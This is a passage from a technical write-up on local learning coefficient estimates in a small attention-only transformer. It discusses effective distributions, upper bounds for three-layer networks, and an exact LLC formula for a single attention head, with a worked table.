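The rest of the model can keep learning, so the total loss may continue to fall. For example, the embedding and unembedding matrices might reach the best bigram table for the corpus around step 900, while the attention heads are only beginning to contribute. The toy model behind forms uses the same idea.

The hypothesis is too flexible to test as it stands. A model has many parts and the data have many subsets, so some pair will probably have a small gradient at any step. A test would have to name the part and the data in advance. For instance, one could measure the gradient of the two embedding matrices at step 900, with the model's heads switched off, and check whether it is smaller than at steps 500 and 2,000.

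*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Chen and Murfet, makes a related idea precise by breaking the statistics of text into modes, which are patterns ranked by strength. One strong mode in the Pile links words that often open a sentence, such as "Additionally" and "Similarly", to the comma that follows. Leaving out the weak modes gives a simplified data source, which Chen and Murfet call the effective distribution. A checkpoint could be at a minimum of the loss for the effective distribution even though training is still lowering the loss on the real text. The LLC estimate would then describe a true minimum of the loss for the effective distribution.

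They prove a theorem that supports this. If the weak modes barely affect the gradient, two sampling chains with the same noise, one run on the full data and the other on the simplified data, stay close together, so their LLC estimates should be similar.

The theorem doesn't apply to the language model because it requires the gradient's maximum rate of change, which is roughly the largest curvature, to be less than $\gamma/n\beta$. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings, $\gamma/n\beta$ is 4.6, while Wang and colleagues found curvatures of about 5,000 in the same model. Meeting the condition would also undermine the estimate, because the estimator undercounts directions with curvatures that low. The idea of an effective distribution may still be right, but the theorem doesn't explain why the estimator seemed to work on this run.

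### Exact values and upper bounds

A theory that predicted the whole LLC curve would need the true LLC at each solution, which is known for only a few kinds of network, including linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) adds upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of activation functions. The bound equals the exact value, where known, for networks with a single input, but it can be too high for networks with two or more. These results concern feed-forward networks, so they don't cover an attention-only transformer as a whole.

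They do cover one piece of it. Freeze everything in the language model except the value and output matrices of one head, and hold the head's attention fixed. The head is then a linear network with 256 inputs, 32 hidden units and 256 outputs. Suppose that the best solution needs the head to pass on $r$ independent directions of information, that the inputs vary in every direction, and that the loss is squared error. The known formula for linear networks then simplifies, for even $r$, to

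$$\lambda=\frac{(32+r)(992-r)}{8}$$

This is the lowest LLC among the equally good solutions. The table compares it with the bound that follows from Kurumadani's theorem.

| Directions needed, $r$ | Exact LLC | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,968 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 4,920 | 4,992 |
| 16 | 5,856 | 5,888 |
| 32 | 7,680 | 7,680 |

The bound is within about 3 percent of the exact value in every row. It would be much less useful for a linear network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The exact LLC there rises from 6 to 8 as the network uses more directions, but the bound is 8 throughout, so it wouldn't reveal the change.

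Going from no directions to 32 would raise the LLC of this one head by 3,712, but the estimate for the whole model rose by only 26.4 during LM1, which confirms that the language model's estimates aren't true LLCs.

The formula also suggests one way the LLC could fall. If a head went from passing on 32 directions to needing only 16, because another head had taken over some of its work, its LLC would drop by 1,824. Some of the multigram heads did change roles around LM3. To check whether any of the language model's heads came to need fewer directions, one could count the directions each head uses at steps 6,500 and 8,500, from the singular values of its combined value and output matrix.
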